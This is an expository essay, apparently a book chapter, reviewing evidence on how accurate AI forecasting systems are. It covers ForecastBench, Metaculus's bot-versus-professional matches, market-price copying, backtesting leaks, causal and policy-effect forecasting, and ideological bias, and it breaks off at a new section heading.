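The argument for deferring to an AI forecaster assumes that it is more accurate than the citizen who consults it. Researchers and forecasting companies mostly debate whether AI forecasters have caught up with superforecasters, which is a higher standard than the citizen needs. Those comparisons are still useful to her because they have produced the most careful measurements of how accurate AI forecasters are and on what kinds of question. Nearly all of these measurements concern event forecasts, not conditional or causal ones.

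### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test made up entirely of questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasters reply. The Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set every two weeks, and a program updates the scores each night as events unfold.

By October 2025 each set had 500 yes/no questions. Half were *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates with figures from public databases. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than in an average 30 days of the previous year. The other half were *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties that summer.

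In July 2024, the institute asked superforecasters and members of the public to answer 200 such questions and took the median forecast of each group. The best language models did only about as well as the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

Later systems answered different questions from earlier ones, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by how badly the market price scored. Lower scores are better, but a forecaster who scores 0.05 has done badly if the market scored 0.01, while one who scores 0.20 has done well if the market scored 0.25. For dataset questions, the institute uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty separately from the skill of the forecasters who answered it.

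*How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the best model in October 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to score about 0.08 by answering every question with either 91% or 9%, and about 0.10 by answering with either 89% or 11%. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131.

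In the same update, the public's median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters ranked above it. The median of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the people who contributed to it, so an AI system that beats the median probably beats the typical citizen by a wider margin.

By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they rule out luck. These results don't prove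 that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them on market questions. The institute gives the July result more weight because dataset questions reward looking up figures and base rates, which machines do well, while market questions often require judgement about an event that will happen at most once.

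### Six matches and a cup

The forecasting site Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by putting the same questions to people and bots at the same time. The people are a team of professional forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site. The bots are the ten that did best on a separate set of questions in the same season. According to Metaculus, ten Pros took part in the spring 2026 match, had three days for each question, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see what the Pros had said.

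Metaculus scores the bot team on each question by

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened).

If the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event, the Pros forecast 70%, and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.70), or about −15. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Match | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
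|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The Pros beat the bots in all six matches, but only three of the leads were too large to attribute to chance. In spring 2025, the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was typically about four fifths of the probability the Pros gave it. A year later, the two probabilities were within about 1% of each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap in the latest match, though the change since the previous match could easily be due to chance.

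Individual rankings favour the humans somewhat more. In the spring match, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer four of them did.

These figures describe the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots that entered in the summer, the combined forecast scored −12.08, about as badly as the elite bot teams of 2024. So a citizen who chooses an AI forecaster without knowing its record has no reason to expect the accuracy of the top ten. Ordinary chatbots are also about six months behind, according to Astral Codex Ten.

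Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup that anyone can enter. The one that ended in September 2026 had hundreds of entrants, and AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winning system belonged to Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who estimates he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. It finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

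Machines won a cup in the same summer that they narrowly lost to the Pros, but they faced different opponents in the two contests. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, and each competes alone, whereas the match pools the forecasts of ten selected professionals who can correct one another. With hundreds of entrants in the cup, some will also finish near the top partly by luck. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results and does not treat them as proof of equality.

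ForecastBench differs from both in its questions. Half come from databases, and all are yes/no, while about a third of the questions in Metaculus's spring match asked for a number or a choice among several options. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.47) and worse on yes/no questions (−2.51), though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The dates also affect the comparison, because the systems the institute ranked in July had improved since the spring match began in January.

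On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems of 2026 were roughly as accurate as very good human forecasters. Nobody has enough data to tell which group is slightly more accurate, and the answer would matter little to a citizen with no forecasting record.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but most of its objections concern facts anyone can check.

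Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that ForecastBench compares AI models, which keep improving, with people who last answered its questions in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges this and says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. For example, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the institute had to link them through other models, some of which had answered the superforecasters' questions and some GPT-4.5's. Each link added uncertainty.

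The frozen baseline can also mislead anyone who follows the published scores. Since March 2026 the institute has reported them on the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best machine scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, shows that neither their forecasts nor their results relative to the market had changed. Their score fell because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and the pool had become harder.

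Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In Good Judgment's own work, superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. So the 2024 baseline probably understates what superforecasters can do. Metaculus's matches largely avoid this problem because the Pros could talk to one another. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited these matches as evidence that humans were leading by a large margin. That was true of the matches up to mid-2025, but the margin has almost disappeared in the two matches since.

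Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment regards these as effectively dataset questions, because a sports database or a climate record settles them. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks on which there is little data.

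This objection is harder to answer than the others, because an average over many subjects can hide poor results on any one of them. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about merger arbitrage, in which investors bet on whether announced company takeovers will go through. It argues that benchmarks with mixed questions leave out the data and tools that specialists use, and so may make AI forecasters look more ready for use than they are.

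The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until the results are out, the claim that AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench rests on forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment fears that the results of another single round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing public competition in which both sides update their forecasts on questions that come from real decision-makers and cover a range of time horizons.

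### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives entrants to its main leaderboard the current market price for each market question. Since prices are usually accurate, a model can do well by repeating them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the price unchanged. Good Judgment complains that the institute's July announcement did not address whether the newer leaders do the same.

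Dominus analyzed more than 420,000 forecasts on resolved market questions to measure how much the entrants improved on the market prices. Submitting the market price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. About three quarters of the leaderboard entries, 204 of 273, scored no better. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6.

The best AI system and the best human forecasters both seem to have improved on the market prices they were given, but Dominus is cautious about even this. He tested 527 forecasters, so a few would appear to beat the market by luck. After he allowed for that, none clearly beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The test was demanding because it used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while the price entrants had seen was from ten days earlier. Dominus also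 warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often arrive at a similar number.

Profits are another sign that some systems do more than repeat market prices, because a bettor can't expect to make money by agreeing with the market. According to the Hindustan Times, FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from market prices, and it gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the sixth-best return in the history of the betting site Kalshi, and people hear more about winners than losers.

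A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, suggests how an AI forecaster can come to depend on the market. The test compared an AI, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better than both. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. This single meeting shows very little, because a 92% forecast had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than a 100% forecast.

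The dependence on market prices matters for questions that have no market, such as whether a congestion charge will cut traffic in a medium-sized city, which hardly anyone bets on. When the institute ran plain models without the prices, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 they would have scored by always answering 50%. With the prices, they scored 68.1. These models had no search tools, so a full forecasting system would do better than 51.5 by finding evidence. The dataset questions are also somewhat reassuring, because they have no market price and AI systems matched the superforecasters on them first. But citizens should expect less accuracy on a local question that no crowd has considered than on an election with millions of dollars staked on it.

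### Will machines pull ahead on geopolitics?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. One reason to agree is that some error in any forecast comes from chance, which nobody can remove. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to the Hindustan Times. If good human forecasters are already close to a similar limit for wars and elections, even a much more capable machine could beat them only slightly.

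The speed of the change between 2025 and 2026 is a reason to doubt the prediction. The bot team's score rose by almost 19 points between the fourth and fifth Metaculus matches, and nothing in the figures shows that it must stop at zero. Telling the Future's author, who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, now thinks they are close. He used to think the models' lack of lived experience would hold them back, but now believes that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that a machine can do that analysis. For one question, for example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

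The results so far don't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since no bot team has beaten the Pros. But they don't test it well, because the matches mixed geopolitics with questions about petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries. A proper test would compare the best systems with a team of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions alone, and let both sides update their forecasts. The two camps would agree beforehand on how large a lead counts as meaningful.

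A more precise test would also need many more questions. Metaculus's spring match had 99, and its confidence interval extended about 3.6 points on either side of the result. Because the interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, getting it down to one point on either side would take about 1,300, or more than a decade of spring matches. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor turn out to be right that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, it will still have matched them, and few voters have that training.

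### Why tests on past events can mislead

Because waiting for events is slow, developers often test their systems on past events instead, which is called backtesting. The difficulty is making sure the system has no access to the outcomes.

A model's training data may already include the outcome of an event it is asked to forecast, so it can give a confident answer without any skill at forecasting. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. That is a fair question only for a model whose training data ends before the end of that year. Developers' stated cut-off dates are often estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts.

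When an AI is tested on past events, search tools can also reveal the outcome. An article published before the event may have since gained a correction or a link to a later story, and a search engine may date a later page too early. The choice of questions can hint at the outcome too. Someone who writes questions by looking through later news is more likely to include "Will the minister resign by June?" if she did resign.

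These problems almost always make AI forecasters look more accurate than they are. Xu and colleagues list leaks of this kind among the main reasons the evidence on AI forecasters is still mixed, and they recommend testing on live questions or on evidence with reliable dates. ForecastBench and Metaculus's matches use live questions, so their results deserve more weight than a company's report that its system would have predicted the last election.

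*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) backtests AI systems on 287 questions on subjects from finance to geopolitics, all posed as of 1 July 2026, after every model tested had finished training. The systems could search an archive and the web, but only for material from before that date. On about a quarter of the questions, the systems did worse on average than someone who always answers 50%.

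That result is compatible with good forecasting. On a yes/no question, a forecaster does worse than a forecast of 50% would whenever she leans the wrong way. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 75% or a 25% chance would lean the wrong way on a quarter of them. The result is still a useful warning to a citizen who consults an AI once, about one decision, because even a forecaster with an excellent record will quite often lean the wrong way.

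### Decades ahead and events without precedent

Many policies take years to have their effects, and there is hardly any record of how accurate AI forecasts are over such periods. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend about four months ahead. ForecastBench's dataset questions include forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the three-year answers from its first human round are not due until July 2027, and the ten-year answers not until July 2034. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

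Evidence on human forecasters is thin too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This is some evidence of how well they forecast over three years, but very little evidence of how well they forecast over eighty.

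Long-range forecasting could be tested by training an AI on nothing later than, say, 1950 and asking it to forecast the decades that followed. Alexander calls this kind of experiment the dream setup. Meanwhile, AI forecasters will answer long-range questions whether or not anyone has tested them on such questions. When Hanania tried Autocast, Metaculus's public tool, he asked it about the chance of a war between the United States and China and whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A probability for 2100 looks just like a probability for next month, but AI forecasters have a track record only on short-range questions.

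Events without precedent are hard to forecast even a short time ahead, because the first use of a new weapon or the collapse of a new kind of currency may have no useful base rate. A forecaster's record is also weak evidence of how accurate her very small probabilities are. Among 100 events to which she gave a 1% chance, one should happen. If three do, she may have underestimated the danger threefold or been unlucky. A larger sample would help show which, but for events that threaten a whole country, collecting one could mean living through more of them.

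Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many respondents to a Forecasting Research Institute survey thought AI does well where there is plenty of numerical data, as in weather, sport and finance, but struggles with geopolitical judgement where data is sparse. These views date from February 2026, before AI caught up on market questions, so they may already be out of date for events a few months ahead.

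AI progress is the one subject on which forecasters have a poor record, and the same survey is an example. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems matched that score in July 2026. They have not clearly beaten it, so the forecasts could still prove right, but the predicted dates now look too late.

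Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In his latest example, from the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics.

Some experts see nothing wrong with the methods of forecasters who have misjudged AI progress. Even a well-calibrated forecaster is sometimes surprised, and advances in AI tend to come together, so a long list of misses may be one large miss counted many times. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate, which works well in fields that change slowly, fails for AI. People who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from building larger models, have predicted AI progress better than people who reasoned from the past.

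Nobody has found a simple correction. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that instructing a system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't work, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out their consequences. The weakness may also affect forecasts that don't mention AI. For example, unemployment in 2040 and the number of school-leavers who will need a degree that year both depend on how much work machines do by then.

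## Whether AI can forecast what a policy would cause

In the example of the congestion charge, the AI forecaster gave traffic a 55% chance of falling by a tenth if the council adopts the charge and 15% if it drops the plan. Even if both figures are perfectly calibrated, the charge itself might do nothing to reduce traffic. Perhaps the council will adopt it only if the national government pays for a new tram line, and the trams alone would account for the difference. A resident who supported the charge because of the 40-point gap would be crediting it with the effect of the trams, and her support for the charge wouldn't necessarily get the trams built.

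A citizen judging a policy needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with the policy and without it. AI systems have built their track records almost entirely on event forecasts, which can be scored by waiting to see what happens. Waiting isn't enough to score a causal forecast, because at most one of the two scenarios it compares will occur. Researchers get around this by replaying a simulated world with one thing changed, or by asking AI systems to predict the results of randomised trials.

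### Bad years and the party in power

Imagine a country where the party in power makes no difference to the economy. There is a 40% chance of a recession before each election. Party A wins 80% of the elections held in a recession and 30% of the others. The next year is bad with probability 70% after a recession and 20% otherwise, whoever wins. In 1,000 such elections, one would expect these results:

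| Before the election | A wins | Bad years after A wins | B wins | Bad years after B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession (400) | 320 | 224 (70%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| No recession (600) | 180 | 36 (20%) | 420 | 84 (20%) |
| All elections (1,000) | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

An AI forecaster asked for the chance of a bad year should answer 52% if party A wins and 28% if party B wins. Both conditional forecasts are right, but a voter would be wrong to blame party A for the 24-point gap, because a recession came before 64% of A's wins and only 16% of B's. Statisticians call the recession a *confounder* because it affects both who wins and what happens afterwards.

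The gap disappears when she compares like with like. After a recession, the chance of a bad year is 70% under either party, and without one it is 20% under either party. To get a single figure for each party, she should weight those two chances by how common recessions are in general, instead of how common they are before that party's wins:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The answer is 40% for both A and B. The two kinds of forecast are written P(bad | A wins), which is 52%, and P(bad | do(A wins)), which is 40%. The "do" means that somebody intervenes from outside to make A win, without changing anything that came before.

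If the forecaster doesn't know about the recessions, it has only the bottom row of the table. A country where party A itself raises the chance of a bad year from 28% to 52% would produce the same totals, and the forecaster couldn't tell the two countries apart however many more elections were recorded in this way. Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. If the forecaster has an economic indicator that correctly shows whether there is a recession 80% of the time, and compares the parties within each reading of the indicator, the gap shrinks only from 24 points to 17.

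An AI forecaster can also adjust for too much. If party A's policies caused a recession after the election, a forecaster that compared only years with the same economic conditions would leave out the harm the voter was asking about. It should adjust only for conditions that were settled before the choice.

Astral Codex Ten describes how an AI might do this. Someone asking in 2025 whether a Democratic win in 2026 would hurt the economy faces the confounding problem in the table, because tariffs or a war could both anger voters and weaken the economy in 2027. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested adding such variables to the forecast's conditions one by one, then changing only the winner. Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people to forecast but fairly easy for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though no study shows how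 well it works. The method's success would depend on a person, or the system itself, identifying the confounders that matter.

FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends an ordinary conditional forecast for conditions that customers don't control. For their own choices, such as how much to fund a project, it recommends a separate function that forecasts the outcome of each option under stated assumptions about the intervention. Customers who pick the right function still need evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

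### What happened when researchers added a condition

According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. This report is second-hand and gives no figures, and better models have since replaced the ones tested. The institute's experts expected AI to get better at conditional questions gradually. They thought it was still worse at them than top superforecasters, wouldn't guess how it compared with the average smart person, and were preparing a proper test.

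In an earlier study from the institute, Karger and colleagues tested a related skill by giving language models combination questions, which ask about two events together. With these questions included, GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.096 for the public and 0.076 for superforecasters. The researchers had not asked the humans the combination questions, so they calculated the humans' answers from their forecasts of the separate events, assuming the events were independent. Forecasting events together matters because the chance of an outcome given a policy is the chance of both divided by the chance of the policy. A forecaster who treats the two as independent will give the outcome the same chance with and without the policy.

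The institute used Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization in which rival nations build cities, trade and fight, to score causal forecasts directly. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, and play on from the same point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, for instance how much gold a nation would have. In two pilots they changed the saved game, once by switching a nation's government to a republic and once by adding 500 gold to its treasury. They told the models about the change and scored the models' forecasts against what happened in the changed game.

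All nine models in the main comparison forecast better on average when told the condition, with gains of 0.013 to 0.062. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition with no content, which hardly changed its Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without it; lower is better). Under the real change of government, its score rose to 0.360. The researchers infer that the model was responding to the change and not just to the conditional wording. But 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The researchers call these pilots demonstrations and don't claim to have measured how good models are at causal forecasting.

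A larger test in the same game, by another group, is more informative and more discouraging. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, used 475 simulated worlds and eleven kinds of change, including changes to a nation's money, cities and attitudes to its rivals. Each model forecast a quantity with and without the change, and the difference was its predicted effect. Its score was

1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects / sum of the sizes of the actual effects).

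A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0, so they did worse than always predicting no effect. Claude Opus 5 did best at −0.08, and the other ten scored between −0.25 and −0.65. Because the game involves chance, the researchers put the best attainable score at 0.39, but chance doesn't explain a negative score.

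The models predicted the direction of an effect better than its size. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a change would raise or lower a quantity, but between 17% and 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice as large as the real effect. Their forecasts also shifted about as much after a placebo change, which should have made almost no difference, as after a real one. A citizen who asks what a policy would do may likewise get a forecast of an effect where there is almost none, because the wording of the question implies that the policy does something.

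A model's skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to its skill at predicting a policy's effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at predicting quantities in undisturbed games but scored −0.25 on effects. Li and colleagues also had four models advise an AI player and compared the results with those of a player that only reviewed its own plans. The advised player did slightly worse on average than the self-reviewing player when the advice came from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, but did better when it came from GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

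Li and colleagues say that success in Freeciv, a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, would not validate policy advice for human societies. Failure in the game is also weak evidence about such advice. A system given a manual of the game's rules and regularities scored 0.13 on effects, so the models probably struggled partly because they didn't know how the game works, and they have read much more about real policy subjects such as schools and taxes.

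### Predicting the results of trials

A randomised trial deals with confounders by assigning people to groups at random. If chance decides who gets a cash grant, the people who get it are on average like those who don't, and any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the grant's effect. Researchers can therefore score causal forecasts against trial results, when they would otherwise have no known answer to use.

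The best evidence so far comes from the economist Eva Vivalt. Researchers often register a plan for a trial before they have results. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) searched two public registries for plans of trials whose results first became public in 2026. One language model turned the plans into questions and another checked them, without access to the results. For example, one question asked how much a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The forecasting models then received the plan and the question, without web access, and gave an expected effect and a range.

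Most of the 14,103 questions did not clearly match a published result. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. A fair test of GPT-6 Astra could use only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released from May 2026 onward, because its training data ended before then.

Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations so that she can compare effects on test scores with effects on incomes. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its average error was 0.098. The mean squared errors on the same 21 papers, with each paper weighted equally, were as follows:

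| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| The mean effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was about 39% lower than the error from always predicting the mean of the other papers. Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, did nearly as well as Astra, so a citizen would lose little accuracy by using it.

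Astra's small errors are less impressive because the effects were also small. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.040, which means that the typical effect (root mean square) was 0.20 standard deviations. Astra's typical error, measured the same way, was 0.146, nearly three quarters as large. Some of this error comes from the trials' own imprecision, since they had limited numbers of participants. On the questions where Vivalt could remove that imprecision, the ratio falls to about 60%. Astra was usually close, and much of the remaining error comes from a few papers that the models got badly wrong.

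The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. These helped indicate when a forecast might be far off, since errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, close enough to 80% that chance could explain the difference. Only GPT-5.1's ranges, at 65.3%, were clearly too narrow. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the simulated games in which about half the outcomes at the longest horizons fell below a level that the model had given them only a 10% chance of falling below.

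The results may already have been in the models' training data. To guard against this, Vivalt used only papers released after each model's stated cut-off date, searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and the press, and prompted the models for any results they could reproduce from memory. Their answers included no results from the papers she kept but some from papers she had already excluded, which suggests that this check could detect at least some leaks. She then removed the best-predicted papers, up to about half the sample, in case their results had leaked. The models' forecasts for the remaining papers were still more accurate than using those papers' mean result as the forecast. She can't rule out that some researchers revised their plans after seeing early results.

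She compared the models with simple statistical rules, not with people answering the same questions. A citizen who knew nothing about a trial might do no better than those rules, but an expert might do much better. The sample also favours trials with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer, whereas voters usually hear about a policy in one sentence of a manifesto.

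*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers used a language model to simulate the responses of participants in each group, and took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. According to Vivalt, their evidence comes mainly from survey experiments in psychology and political science, along with some very large studies that test many treatments at once. Survey experiments mostly measure what people say soon after they read something, while Vivalt's trials cover a broader range of economic interventions. Together, the two studies make it less likely that the models' success at forecasting depends on one method or one kind of experiment.

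### From a trial to a national law

A city might test a congestion charge by billing only 500 of its drivers. The trial would show how often those drivers stay at home, but 500 drivers are too few to cause wider changes. It therefore would not show whether, under a citywide charge, other drivers would take up the freed road space, shops would move out of the centre, or the council would spend the money on buses.

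Such side effects can cancel a benefit completely. Suppose a town has 200 jobseekers and 100 vacancies, and a trial trains 20 of the jobseekers. If 16 of them find work, the other 180 people share the remaining 84 jobs. The trial reports that 80% of the trained people found work, against 47% of the rest. Now a national law trains everybody. If the number of vacancies stays at 100, half the jobseekers find work, exactly as before. An AI that predicted the trial perfectly would mislead a voter who applied its answer to the law. (Training might also lead employers to create jobs, but a trial this small couldn't show that either.)

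National laws also face problems that trials mostly avoid. The officials who run them have less time or interest than researchers do, firms look for loopholes, and the next government may repeal them. A one-year trial also provides little evidence about the effects of a pension reform meant to last forty years.

A language model that predicts behaviour well under existing rules may not be able to predict how it would change under new ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict which of China's self-employed and casual workers join a pension scheme, and which scheme they choose. On a measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on people from the survey used to train it and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys. The researchers suggest using it to simulate reforms. But the scores measure predictions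 about workers under the rules of the time, and the model's inputs included whether each worker had paid in before. A worker who paid last year will probably pay this year, which helps the model predict enrolment, but that pattern might not hold if a reform doubled the minimum contribution.

When a rule changes for everyone at once, its actual effect is uncertain, which makes forecasts of that effect hard to check. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on five rule changes in the fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network, such as the introduction of payments for approved notes. The models had some success predicting whether activity would rise, fall or stay about the same, but simulations built with their help reproduced the daily figures poorly. The researchers identified rises and falls by comparing activity with an estimate of what would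 have happened under the old rules, and they don't claim that the new rules caused the changes in activity.

Economists face the same difficulty with laws, and they often deal with it by comparing places that adopted a policy with similar places that did not. Two of the 39 studies that Vivalt first collected use this method, one to study school phone bans and the other to study restrictions on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. These policies are much closer to what voters argue about than a shop's pricing offers, but two studies are far too few to show how accurate AI forecasts of laws' effects are. Researchers could collect more such studies wherever states or cities adopt a policy at different times.

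*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can design a study that isolates a policy's effect, using 744 published studies of real policies. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 overall and chose the right statistical model only 49.3% of the time. Newer models may do better, and a model could guess an effect well without being able to design a study of it. But an AI forecaster that adjusts for confounders has to choose what to compare with what, which is much the same task as designing a study.

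### Which way the models lean

Errors about the effects of policy matter more if they all favour one side. Suppose a city considers raising its minimum wage. Someone who favours markets might expect employers to hire fewer people, while someone who favours government intervention might expect employment to hold steady because workers have more to spend. A model that has learned one of these expectations could present it as a forecast.

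In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias using 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each finding, they asked four language models which result each ideological side would expect, without showing them the published result. The two sides' expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of those. Two economics professors checked a sample of the labels and accepted over 93%.

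The researchers then asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence supported the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it supported the market one. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence supported the interventionist expectation, and the largest gap exceeded 17 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the other way, by 0.9 and 3.3 points. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only one point in trade. The overall gap was still 9.5 points when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty.

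A gap in accuracy between interventionist and market cases could also arise without ideology. The published results supported the interventionist side in 57.7% of the 878 cases. Someone who knew nothing about the individual cases and guessed the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time would be right in 57.7% of the interventionist cases and 42.3% of the market ones, a gap of 15 points. When the models' answers matched one side, they matched the interventionist side 59.5% of the time, about two points more often than the published results did. Taken together, their answers were therefore close to the balance of the published research.

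This doesn't much help a citizen asking about one health policy. If the market expectation happens to be right for that policy, the AI is more likely to get the direction of the effect wrong, and it will sound just as sure. The test also used published findings, which the models may have read. With a new policy, they have less to recall, so prior expectations can influence their forecasts more.

Bias in AI forecasts about candidates can be hard to recognise. *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Grok of economic and policy outcomes for 2025 under Kamala Harris and under Donald Trump, with 500 trials for each model and measure. All three models forecast better outcomes under Harris, and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, showed the largest gaps. That could reflect a shared political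 leaning, a sound assessment of the two programmes, or an assumption that Harris would win only if the economy was already healthy. Nobody can score the forecasts for Harris, because only Trump took office.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

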